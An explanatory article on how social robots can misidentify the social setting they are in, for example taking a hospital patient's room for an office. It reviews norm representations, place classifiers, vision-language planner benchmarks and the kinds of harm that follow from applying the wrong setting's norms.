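# What happens when a robot misreads the social setting it is in

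## How does a robot's reading of its setting decide which norms it follows?

A social robot works among people and has to fit in with what they are doing. It may carry supplies through a hospital, show visitors round a museum or keep an older person company at home. Most of the unwritten rules people follow in these places hold only in some situations. For example, many people object to talking in a library but not in a restaurant. Researchers in human-robot interaction therefore want robots to follow context-specific norms, which means first working out what kind of situation they are in and then applying the rules that belong there. A robot that misjudges the situation can follow the corresponding rules perfectly and still behave badly.

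In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital delivery robot mistakes a patient's room for an office because its camera picks out a desk, a swivel chair, a screen and a man with papers on his lap. It drives straight in, says good morning at corridor volume and reads out the label on the box it has brought, as it does in every office so that the recipient can check the order. This would bother nobody in an actual office, but here it interrupts a nurse taking the man's blood pressure and lets his neighbour hear that the box holds incontinence pads.

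At least five rules differ between the two rooms. Real offices and wards vary, but a typical pair might look like this:

| | Office | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | An open door is enough | Knock and wait for an answer |
| Volume | Ordinary speaking voice | Low voice, since someone may be asleep |
| Private matters | Read the label aloud | Never name the contents in front of others |
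| Staff at work | Hold your course | Give way to nurses and doctors |
| Interrupting | A short interruption is fine | Wait until care or conversation has finished |

### Setting, norm and norm set

A norm is a community's shared instruction to do, or not to do, a type of action in a given setting. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) add that enough members of the community must follow the instruction and that they must demand this of each other. The second condition separates norms from habits. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a common habit.

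Norms are duties, prohibitions or permissions. Duties range from "suggested" to "required", and prohibitions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes each norm with five items: the community, the context, the action, the direction and strength of the demand, and the share of people who comply. If the context changes, the other items may change too. All the norms that apply in a setting make up its norm set. The right-hand column of the table shows a small part of the norm set of a patient's room.

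A setting is the kind of social situation the robot is in, which depends on the place, what is going on there, and who is present in what role. A robot usually has a map with room names on it, but these aren't enough to identify the setting because the same room can have different uses. A boardroom may hold a budget meeting on Tuesday morning and a leaving party on Friday evening. A robot that circulates with drinks and chats to people is doing its job at the party, but would be a nuisance at the meeting.

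Roles matter as much as events. A waiter and a customer in the same restaurant are subject to different norms. The submitted version of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a machine that learns by watching a classroom but ignores roles. It would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, formalize this point. They define an institution as a bundle of norms, roles, actions and objects that is separate from any physical place. Football is an institution in this sense. When children decide to play it in a meadow, they connect it to their surroundings by treating two trees as the goalposts, Tom as the goalkeeper and the meadow as the pitch, which Tomic and colleagues call "grounding". In their terms, the delivery robot has grounded the office institution in the wrong room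 and given the patient the role of an employee.

Researchers often use the term "social context" without defining it. Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, searched the main robotics venues for 2012 to 2023 and found 58 papers that made real use of the term. Only four defined it. One definition covered the physical environment, the grouping of the people, their relative status and their roles, which is close to the definition of a setting used here. Another covered the positions and velocities of the people nearby. A robot built on this definition could steer politely round the nurse without recognising that it was in a patient's room.

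### Four steps from sensors to behaviour

Between the doorway and the loud greeting lie four steps, and each takes its input from the one before.

The robot first uses cameras, microphones, clocks and maps to pick up features of its setting, such as a desk, a bed rail, a uniform, low voices, the hour and a room number.

The robot then judges the setting. Malle and colleagues propose that it estimate overall likelihood, so that the features taken together can make one setting more probable than any other even if some of its usual features are missing. They find a checklist of compulsory features for each setting implausible. The estimate gives each possible setting a probability. With invented numbers, the delivery robot might assign 70% to an office, 25% to a patient's room and 5% to anything else. If its software then passes on only the most probable setting, the 25% chance of a patient's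 room is discarded, and nothing the robot does afterwards will reflect that uncertainty.

In the third step, the robot activates the norms. Two accounts of how this happens go back to *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015). In the first, the robot classifies the setting as a whole, which activates the entire set of norms for that setting. In the second, individual features (a chair, someone else's phone, a person giving a speech) each activate their own norms, without any overall classification. The designer then relies on the right features occurring together often enough to activate the right combination of norms.

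The designer's choice of account affects what an error looks like. On the whole-setting account, one wrong verdict changes every norm, so the delivery robot gets all five rows of the table wrong. On the feature account, its behaviour would be mixed. The desk might prompt the loud greeting while the blood-pressure cuff made it wait. That is probably safer for some errors, but both rooms have a desk, and the feature account struggles when a feature's meaning depends on the setting around it. Malle and colleagues also sketch a combination in which a few early norms narrow down the likely setting. The robot then looks for features that would confirm or refute that guess, and checks the norms it now expects against what the people present are doing. A delivery robot built this way might have noticed that the nurse was nearly whispering.

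Finally, the robot chooses an action. Malle and colleagues propose that duties create goals, permissions confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions stop a goal when pursuing it would involve a forbidden action or consequence. Ribino and Lodato describe a post office robot that works similarly. When an older customer arrives, it revises its plan, adding actions that the norms of the situation call for and deleting those they rule out.

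Checking every possible action against every prohibition would soon overwhelm the robot's computer. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that it plan mainly from the duties of its setting, which are few and safe to pursue "if the right ones are activated". This saves computation but makes the second step even more important. The delivery robot followed a duty that belonged to an office when it read out the label, and so embarrassed the patient.

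### Norms with a measure of doubt

Even a robot that knows where it is may be unsure what the rules are. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, build that doubt into the notation. They write a norm as

N = D_C^[α, β] A

Here C is the context, A is an action or a state, and D is one of three operators: O for obligatory, F for forbidden, or P for permissible. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the ends of an uncertainty interval. They come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that, unlike ordinary probability, can leave some of the evidence uncommitted. The lower number, α, measures the support for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the support against it, so the gap between them is the share of evidence not committed to either side.

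The paper illustrates this with five norms for a library, using made-up intervals. The last three columns follow from the intervals by subtraction.

| Norm in the library | Interval | For | Against | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
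| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The duty to be quiet has strong support and no evidence against it. The evidence on the ban on talking is mixed. Some supports it (a sign on the wall, say), slightly more counts against it (people chatting at the checkout desk), and the rest points neither way. The intervals for this ban and for "talking is obligatory" are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the ban's as wider. The interval for "talking is obligatory" is near 0, so the robot can be fairly sure there is no such norm, while the ban's is around the middle, so the robot cannot tell whether the ban exists.

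The small C is the important symbol for setting errors, because the interval expresses only how sure the robot is of the norm *given* the context, not how sure it is that it is in that context. The delivery robot may hold "greeting people aloud is permissible in an office" at [0.9, 1], based on excellent evidence from a thousand offices, but none of that evidence applies in a patient's room. A robot therefore needs separate measures of doubt for its norms and its setting, since high confidence in a norm can easily be mistaken for confidence that the norm applies where the robot is.

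### How much do norms really change from one setting to the next?

A misread setting would hardly matter if most norms held everywhere. Sarathy and colleagues report two experiments relevant to whether they do. A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describes the method more fully.

In the first experiment 100 people, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at pictures of everyday scenes. There were eight scenes in all, among them a library, a boardroom, a cave, a jogging path and a restaurant, and each person saw four. For each picture they had 60 seconds to type whatever came to mind in answer to one question. Some people listed what one is allowed to do there, others what one is not allowed to do, and others what one is supposed to do. The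 researchers took the seven most frequent answers for each scene. Of the top prescribed actions, 95% came up for one scene only. For permitted actions the figure was 84%. (In the companion paper only five of the 56 top permitted actions recur in a second scene, which would put the share nearer 91%. Neither paper explains the difference, and it changes little.)

In the second experiment, a new group of 360 people judged actions instead of suggesting them. They saw the same pictures, each with 14 actions: the seven that the first group had named most often for that scene and seven from the top answers for other scenes. They accepted the scene's own permitted actions 97% of the time and the actions from other scenes 66% of the time. The rate for actions from other scenes was 43% for the library and 75% for the jogging path.

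That 66% should temper the 95% and the 84%. People may think of an action in only one setting and still find it acceptable in others. Nobody lists "sitting" for a jogging path, but few would object to it. For a robot with the wrong norm set, the borrowed actions are the better guide, because it would be acting on permissions from another setting. By these people's judgement, it would go wrong about one time in three. That figure is rough, since robots do not pick their actions at random from a list.

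The effect is clearer for single actions than in the averages. All respondents thought talking was permissible in the boardroom, and 42% thought so in the library. For walking about, the figures were 32% in the boardroom and 91% in the library. Sarathy and colleagues fed such answers one by one to a learning algorithm, which produced intervals of [0.62, 1.0] for talking in the boardroom and [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. So a machine can learn norms that differ by setting, at least when it knows which setting each observation comes from. When a simulated learner's context detector was unreliable, it learned different norms.

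Prohibitions are more likely than duties to apply in more than one setting. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people the same kinds of picture and examined the ten most frequent answers for each scene. They found that 87.5% of prescriptions (duties) and 82.5% of permissions appeared in only one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. A robot that misreads its setting may therefore still have many of the right prohibitions, even though most of its duties are wrong.

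Response times in the same study fit the idea that seeing a scene directly brings its duties to mind. People took about 1.09 seconds to confirm a duty typical of the scene and 1.33 seconds to confirm one borrowed from another scene. Prohibitions showed no such advantage (1.52 seconds for typical ones and 1.37 for borrowed ones). Malle and colleagues suggest that people recall a prohibition only once they are considering the act it forbids.

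These findings don't establish how much a misreading would matter for a hospital robot. The researchers used only eight scenes, chosen to be distinct and all in public places, which excluded patients' rooms. The respondents were online workers looking at photographs, and ward nurses might not agree with them. Malle and colleagues also concede that true context specificity may be lower than their free-listing task suggests. A robot is more likely to confuse settings that look alike than a cave and a boardroom, and similar-looking settings may well share more norms than these eight did. If so, confusing them would break fewer norms, though the broken ones could still include the one about reading out the label.

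### Other faults that produce the same loud greeting

A setting error occurs when a robot mistakes its setting for another and applies the other setting's norms. The patient in the bed cannot tell whether this has happened, because at least three other faults produce the same behaviour.

A robot may break a norm because it doesn't know the norm, rather than because it has misread the setting. Suppose a nurse tells a robot that is talking loudly, "This is a patient's room." If the robot had misread the setting, the correction is enough, and it lowers its voice. If it has never learnt that people speak quietly in patients' rooms, it will accept the correction and carry on at full volume. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* makes the converse point that a robot that already knows "if C then A" still has to recognise when C holds. A robot may also hold a norm that nobody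 else does, which a note in the published chapter of *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* calls an "illusory norm". This too is a mistake about the rule, not the setting.

Recent benchmarks test parts of this distinction. *NormAct* (2026) gives a robot's planning software an everyday goal in a scene where an unstated norm applies, such as turning off a tap or not interrupting. The planner gets no hint, the broad category of the norm, or the rule itself. A planner that succeeds only when given the rule probably lacked it, while one that needs only the category probably had the rule but failed to recognize that it applied. None of the three conditions names the setting, so a planner that fails without a hint may also have misread it.

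*LUDIUS* (2026) tests for another kind of failure, in which a model has the right rule for this home in its instructions but follows what is customary in most homes. It reverses the relevant house rules in 11 household episodes and checks whether models that passed under the original rules also pass under the reversed ones.

Norms can also conflict when a robot has read its setting correctly, and telling it where it is would not resolve the conflict. Hospital procedure might require it to confirm a patient's name aloud while the man in the next bed is asleep. People handle such conflicts all the time. Sarathy and colleagues describe someone whose phone rings in a library. The person whispers "hold on", walks out and takes the call outside, which respects both the duty to answer and the ban on phone conversations, with only a short whisper in the library. Malle and colleagues propose that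 a robot weigh conflicting norms by how strongly the community demands each one.

Finally, a robot may break a norm on purpose. For example, it should shout if the patient is about to slip out of bed. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle counts knowing when one norm overrides another as part of human competence. Tomic and colleagues note a consensus among researchers that agents in open systems may decide to break a norm and accept the consequences. A robot that does so has registered the norm and can give its reason for breaking it. The delivery robot has no breach to explain, because its log records every action as complying with a norm.

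## Why do robots misread the setting they are in?

Why a delivery robot mistakes a patient's room for an office depends partly on how its software uses a camera image to decide which social norm applies. Engineers use two main designs.

One kind of robot uses a classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to score every setting on a fixed list. The robot picks the setting with the highest score and follows the norms for that setting. A misreading is easy to find afterwards because the log will contain the name of the setting the robot picked, such as "office".

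A robot may rely on a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. The model receives the camera picture, an errand and a list of possible actions, and writes a plan. The plan may never name the setting, so reading it may not show whether the model misread the setting or left out a norm that applies there.

### Settings that look alike

Offices and patients' rooms contain much of the same furniture. A few objects clearly identify a room, but most are weaker clues. In *Intelligent Spatial Perception by Building Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs for Indoor Scenarios* (2025), language models correctly named every room that contained a toilet. But according to *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (2025), text-only language models have trouble telling apart rooms that share similar objects, and adding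 visual features helps.

Designers can also write rules for the hard cases. *D-VLC* (2026), a system for teams of robots in unknown buildings, prompts its model to call a workspace a meeting room if it has no personal, long-term work equipment. Another rule requires the model to call an area a corridor if it is at least three times as long as it is wide and holds four objects or fewer, whatever the objects are. A hospital bay of that shape with a bed, a locker, a chair and a drip stand would fit the rule, so the robot would treat a patient's sleeping area as a corridor to drive through.

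A robot may also misidentify the objects in a room. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small vision-language model list the objects and name the room in pictures from simulated homes. When the model reported a desk, it was right 7.4% of the time. In 92% of the false alarms, there was no desk anywhere on the robot's route. The researchers got better results by relabeling every reported desk as a dining table. The robot that mistook a patient's room for an office, partly because it reported a desk, could well have been looking at the table over his bed.

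An older system shows how most of a network's mistakes can involve the same label. *A Deep Learning Approach To Multi-Context Socially-Aware Navigation* (Banisetty, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on internet pictures to recognise hallways, art galleries, vending machines and "other". The label determined how the robot moved. In a gallery it kept out of the space between a visitor and a painting, and in a hallway it kept to the right. On 400 new internet pictures, the network correctly identified 99% of the galleries, 95% of the hallways, 97% of the vending machines and 92% of the "other" pictures. It made 17 mistakes in total, and the published precision figures imply that in 12 of them it labelled something else a gallery. This may be because many living rooms also have pictures on the wall.

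The network correctly classified 58 of 60 photographs from the researchers' own campus. It misclassified one gallery and one vending machine, and judging by the precision figures, it labelled one of them a hallway and the other "other".

### One category, many appearances

A classifier can also fail because two places of the same kind look nothing alike. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, through ten places at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. Pepper's pictures of the two bathrooms are drastically different.

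At each place Pepper turned its head from side to side and filmed for 20 seconds. A network that had already learned from a large collection of place photographs turned each frame into a list of numbers. Pepper grouped similar lists and stored the average of each group, called a centroid. At the next place it measured the distance from the new list, x, to every stored centroid, c. It treated the place as a new category if even the nearest one was too far away:

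smallest distance between x and any c > D

D is a threshold that the researchers set in advance. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, evidently by mistake.) If the place was near enough, a small network assigned it to one of the categories Pepper had already learned.

Pepper recognised four out of five new categories as new and correctly named four out of five known ones, or 80% in each case. With so few trials, a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 99% would fit either result. One of the four successes with new categories was also guaranteed, since Pepper had no categories when it reached the first place. The task was hard, though, because Pepper had seen just one earlier example of each known category. An experimenter typed in the correct label after every guess, and Pepper never had to choose an action based on a wrong guess.

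A robot can misread its setting at any value of D, the limit on how different two places can be and still count as the same kind. If D is small, the robot treats a second bathroom as a new kind of place and can't use what it learned in the first. A large D can make it treat an unfamiliar place as a familiar one and follow norms that don't belong there.

### Rooms put to a new use

Sometimes a robot misreads a setting because people are using a correctly identified room for something else. Mozos, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the semantic classification of indoor places by mobile robots*, point out that the pandemic turned many kitchen tables into offices. They argue that a robot should keep the conflicting labels its classifier produces instead of forcing one label on the whole room. Their map of one simulated living room includes an office and a storage area. In a search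 test, robots with such maps needed fewer viewpoints to find objects that weren't in their most likely place.

In future work, Mozos and colleagues want to separate compatible confusions (a kitchen can be an office) from incompatible ones (a corridor cannot be a toilet). This would help a robot that has to follow norms, but the robot would also have to recognise what people are doing, because a table and chair only show that someone could work there, not whether anyone is working there now. They leave recognising activities to future work as well.

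New uses also make accuracy harder to measure. *Intelligent Spatial Perception by Building Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs for Indoor Scenarios* acknowledges that the true label of an indoor area can be subjective. Some of the errors in any such test probably occur in places that two people would label differently.

### Doorways and changing views

A moving robot's camera often shows just a wall or half a cupboard, whereas people tend to photograph a room from an angle that shows what it is. The angle matters even when the robot is standing still. In *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026), a Pepper robot connected to a vision-language model recognised that someone was working at a computer, but reported a laptop from some views and a tablet from others.

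Pandey and colleagues tested how a model's room labels change as a robot moves through a home. The robot made 200 simulated trips through homes with four types of room, and the model labeled the room in each picture in turn. It was right for 45.5% of the pictures, only slightly better than the 44% it would have scored by always answering "bedroom". The label changed 13.6 times per trip, while the robot changed rooms 2.1 times. A robot that used these labels to choose which social norms to follow would have switched norms about every third picture.

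The remedy was to keep one label from one doorway to the next. With sharper pictures and a better prompt, the model got 49.6% of the pictures right. Taking a vote over all the pictures between two doorways raised this to 61.5%, and a classifier that also used the objects reached 72.2%. The simulator signalled exactly when the robot passed through a door, which a real robot would have to work out for itself. Voting also has a drawback: if the vote goes wrong, the robot keeps the wrong label until it leaves the room.

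A robot in a doorway can also see objects in the next room. Pandey and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a simple question-answering program a perfect record of every visible object. The program answered 80.4% of questions about the trip correctly when they filed each object under the room the object was in, but only 59.9% when they filed it under the room the robot was in. A robot in a corridor that recognizes every object perfectly could therefore still count a bed it sees through an open door as evidence about the corridor.

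The 2021 system had flickering labels as well, and Banisetty and colleagues smoothed them with a rolling average. They also dealt with settings that depend on how people stand, not on the room. From laser measurements of people's legs, the robot calculated how circular a group was:

C = 4π × area / perimeter²

C measures circularity and is 1 for a perfect circle and close to 0 for a line. Using C and a similar measure of straightness, a classifier separated conversation circles from queues without error in 341 examples, some simulated and some real. Its output still fluctuated when the same people moved from a circle into a line. Banisetty and colleagues say that a misreading lasting a fraction of a second shouldn't matter. That is reasonable for steering, but if a robot starts reading out a label in that time, people will already have heard it.

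### Settings that are not on the list

A standard classifier has no way to answer "none of these". It produces a raw score z for each setting on its list and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(setting i) = exp(z_i) / sum of exp(z_j) over all settings j on the list

The probabilities always add up to 1, even when every setting on the list fits poorly. Suppose the delivery robot is in a patient's room, but its list contains only office, corridor and meeting room, so it cannot give the correct answer. If the raw scores for those three settings are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 (invented for this example), the robot assigns a probability of 73% to office, 16% to corridor and 11% to meeting room.

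*Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes how neural networks confidently place unknown things in known categories. Early methods for catching these errors flagged anything whose highest category score was low. Unknown things tend to get lower scores, but not reliably enough to solve the problem.

One alternative is Pepper's distance threshold, and another is to train the classifier on examples of "something else", as Banisetty and colleagues did. Their "other" pictures showed kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms, so the network learned to recognise those rooms rather than unfamiliar places in general. They left "other" out of the campus test, and its performance in unfamiliar real places remains unknown. When the network chose "other", the robot switched to ordinary navigation, heading for its goal and avoiding collisions.

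### Scores that claim too much

Even with the right settings on the list, the setting probabilities may be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier labels 100 rooms as offices and gives each label 90% confidence. If about 90 of them are offices, it is well calibrated. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and a robot that trusts any label above 90% will misread 40 rooms without noticing. (These numbers are invented.)

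A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be poorly calibrated, because it may assign the same high confidence to its errors as to its correct answers. Calibration is also specific to the places where it was measured. A classifier trained mostly on bedrooms will probably lean towards "bedroom" even in a building with few bedrooms.

Another reason the navigation robot needed good calibration is that it ran two separate models, one for pictures and one for laser data, and chose its norms depending on their confidence scores. If one model was overconfident, the robot could choose that model's label for that reason alone. Banisetty and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, but neither they nor Ayub and Wagner report checking calibration. Pandey and colleagues calibrate their system in a different sense, by adjusting which object names to keep, drop or change rather than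 how confident the model is.

These three teams' results come from campuses, internet pictures and simulated homes. None of the teams tested its system in a hospital, so the results don't show how often a robot would misidentify a patient's room.

### Planning straight from the picture

The newer design may not produce a label to check, so tests of it measure what the robot does. The most detailed is *NormAct*, the benchmark of everyday goals and unstated norms, which has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks. The planner receives an image of the scene from the robot's position and a copy with every object numbered. It returns a list of actions, such as moving to an object, knocking on a door or speaking to someone, and has up to three rounds to finish. Every scene has at least one solution that achieves the goal without breaking the norm.

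GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all vision-language models, served as planners. Without any hint about norms, they achieved the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 runs, complied with the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 runs, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

A broad hint such as "Please follow traffic rules" raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

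| Compliance with the norm (%) | No hint | Broad hint | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Avoiding interruption | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoiding private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Returning shared objects | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |

A reminder was nearly enough to get the planner to give way, but it broke the queueing norm in two-thirds of runs even when given the exact rule. Following a norm could also make it harder to complete the errand. In the interruption task, the planner is lost and has to ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. With the exact rule it interrupted less often, but the share of runs that met both the norm and the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

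A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the failures into four types. In "norm inference" failures, the planner showed no sign of recognizing that a norm applied. In "cue-to-action" failures, it had the relevant information but didn't turn it into the right action. "Perception-grounding" failures came from misidentifying a person, object, room or path. In "goal-norm tradeoff" failures, the planner gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal.

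Without a hint, 79.7% of all runs failed. Norm inference failures made up 47.3% of all runs, tradeoffs 6.8%, and the other two types together about 25.6%. With the exact rule, norm inference failures fell to 12.5% and tradeoffs rose to 21.9%. These labels are only a rough guide. One of the researchers checked 120 of them, with the model's answer in view, and agreed with 97.

### Is it harder to notice the evidence or to know the norm?

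To find out what the planners lacked, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same scenes. In one condition, a person described the relevant facts, such as water running from a tap, without stating the norm. In another, a search program picked five general norms from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 social norms. In a third, a small model called NormPredictor generated a short description and a suggested norm from the picture.

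| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal achieved (%) | Norm followed (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Broad hint | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Description of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| NormPredictor's text | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

A description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself, while the retrieved norms barely helped. *NormAct* interprets this to mean that planners have more trouble finding the relevant evidence in a scene than accessing general norms. If that is right, more rules would do little to help the delivery robot, but telling it that "a nurse is taking a patient's blood pressure" might help a lot.

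The comparison between the descriptions and the retrieved norms is not entirely fair. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was testing and picked out the facts that mattered, which gave the planner a large hint. The description for private rooms even says that the object is in someone else's bedroom and that the planner needs to consider whether to enter. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so they may have failed because the search program picked the wrong ones, not because knowing norms is useless.

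NormPredictor's results also show that the right information doesn't guarantee the right plan. It identified the correct norm in 94% of the private-room scenes, but Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal while following the norm in only 16% of them.

### Misread, or seen and ignored?

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. Each question asks what the person wearing the camera should do next and why. People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and 22.1% without the video. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. The questions are also deliberately hard, because the researchers looked for cases where norms conflict and removed questions that a model could answer without seeing anything.

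Rezaei and colleagues then examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks. They attribute over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. As in *NormAct*, the models mostly seem to perceive what is there but fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

Neither study counts setting errors separately, though, and they can be classed as failures of either perception or norm reasoning. Rezaei and colleagues describe a video that Gemini 1.5 Pro misread as a leg press exercise, so it chose to support the lift. Working from a written description, o3-mini mistook housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women needed help. These are setting errors because each model chose an action that would have suited the situation it had wrongly identified. But Rezaei and colleagues list "situational misinterpretation" as a failure of norm reasoning, not perception, so some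 of the 70% may be misread settings. Similarly, a planner in *NormAct* that mistook a private bedroom for a shared room would show no awareness of the norm, and its error could easily be classed as "norm inference".

Individual tasks are more informative than the totals. In the mopping task, planners without a hint found the mop, picked it up and cleaned the floor in 62.7% of runs, but they never put the mop back. It is hard to see what they could have misread, so they seem to have seen the scene correctly and left out the norm. The dishes task is similar. The queue task is ambiguous, because a planner that cuts in may have mistaken the people waiting for bystanders, or may have recognised the queue and failed to find its end. In the private-room task, the goal mentions a friend's house, so the planner was told part of the setting, but it may still have missed whose bedroom it was entering.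 Some people would also take the friend's request to find his ball as permission to look there.

The results for Pepper, the campus robot and the simulated homes are clearer in one respect, because a wrong label is by definition a misread setting. Researchers could get the same clarity from a planner by asking it to name the setting, but they would have to ask after its plan was final. A description of the scene tripled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance, so having to produce one beforehand might change the behaviour they wanted to explain.

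## What goes wrong when a robot follows the norms of another setting?

When a robot mistakes a patient's room for an office, the error affects nobody until the robot acts on it or fails to act because of it. The effect then depends on whether each of the two settings forbids the act, requires it or leaves it optional. Ayub and Wagner used almost the same three categories with the robot Pepper. In each new place, Pepper asked its human partner which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permissible there. A robot may do an optional act or leave it undone, so "optional" is narrower than "permissible", which also covers required acts.

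### Nine combinations of belief and fact

The delivery robot is in a patient's room but mistakes it for an office. In the table below, the rows give an act's status in an office, and the columns give the same act's status in a patient's room. The rules are illustrations, and those in actual hospitals will differ.

| | Forbidden in a patient's room | Optional in a patient's room | Required in a patient's room |
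|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden in an office | Match: it leaves the drawers shut | Needless restraint: it leaves the man's slippers out of his reach | Missed duty: it tells nobody that he is climbing out of bed |
| Optional in an office | False permission: it says good morning at corridor volume | Match: it parks near the window | Missed duty: it drives in without knocking |
| Required in an office | False permission: it reads out the label on the box | Misplaced duty: it waits by the bed for a signature | Match: it checks that it has the right person |

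In the three matching cells, the robot is wrong about the setting but still does the right thing. The other six cells contain four kinds of failure.

A false permission occurs when the robot thinks it is in a setting that allows or requires an action, and so does something that its actual setting forbids. The greeting and the reading of the label are both examples, but the robot would make the second mistake more often. Reading out the label is required in an office, so the robot will do it in every patient's room it mistakes for one. A greeting is optional in an office, so the robot might have entered silently.

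A missed duty is a required act that the robot doesn't recognise as required. Office norms let visitors choose whether to knock at an open door, so the robot might still have knocked by chance. But office norms forbid the robot to report on people's movements, so it would never have reported that the man was climbing out of bed.

Needless restraint and misplaced duty are errors about acts that are optional in the patient's room. The robot doesn't touch the slippers because office norms forbid it to handle people's belongings, and it waits for a signature that nobody on the ward needs. Neither error breaks a norm of the ward, but the man goes without a small favour and the robot wastes a few minutes.

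If the robot makes the opposite mistake and takes an office for a patient's room, it makes three kinds of error. It refuses to read out the label although the recipient has to check the order, which is a missed duty. It knocks and waits at an open door, which is a misplaced duty. It alerts the nurses when an accountant gets up from his chair, which is a false permission.

Some events fit two cells, depending on how one describes them. Driving in without knocking is a missed duty if the act is knocking, and a false permission if the act is entering unannounced. Anyone counting failures should therefore describe each act in only one way, or the totals will depend on the wording.

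### Why recognition accuracy is a poor measure of social harm

A hospital might have a linen store and an equipment store with the same norms. A robot that confuses them makes a recognition error every time, but it still follows the right norms and nobody is worse off. Recognition accuracy falls as much for this error as for the one in the patient's room.

A better count would also include how much the norms differ:

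wrong norms = sum of n(i, j) × d(i, j) over all pairs of different settings i and j

Here n(i, j) is the number of visits on which the robot takes setting i for setting j, and d(i, j) is the number of acts whose status differs between the two. Accuracy depends only on n. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one robot misreads 5 visits out of 100, each time taking a patient's room for an office. Six acts in the table above have a different status in the two rooms, so the robot applies 5 × 6 = 30 wrong norms. A second robot misreads 20 visits out of 100 but confuses only the two stores. No act differs in status between them, so it applies 20 × 0 = 0 wrong norms. The second robot is the better choice for the ward, even though its accuracy is 80% and the first robot's is 95%.

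The count d should include only acts the robot can perform. A robot without a loudspeaker can't read out a label, so it has less to get wrong than one that talks. The count is also only a rough guide to harm. Some failures are far worse than others, and a wrong norm matters only when the situation it covers arises. A wrong norm about dropped slippers, for example, matters only on visits when a patient drops them.

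Two errors that reduce a network's accuracy equally can affect the people nearby differently. If the network that Banisetty and colleagues trained for navigation mistakes a living room for an art gallery, the robot makes a detour to avoid passing between someone and a picture on the wall. If it mistakes a gallery for a hallway, the robot may drive between a visitor and a painting.

### The same robot on two wards

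A robot can also cause trouble when it recognizes the setting correctly, if its label for that setting covers places with different norms. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital and found "dramatic differences" between the medical and post-partum units in how people responded to it.

*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010) summarises why oncology staff saw a hospital robot as an inefficient worker that couldn't react to anything urgent, while post-natal staff saw it as a useful colleague. Oncology staff faced constant emergencies and often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. The robot kept to fixed hours and needed someone to load its linen, so if everyone was busy, the job didn't get done. In the post-natal unit, emergencies were rarer and a member of the maintenance staff was always there to load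 it.

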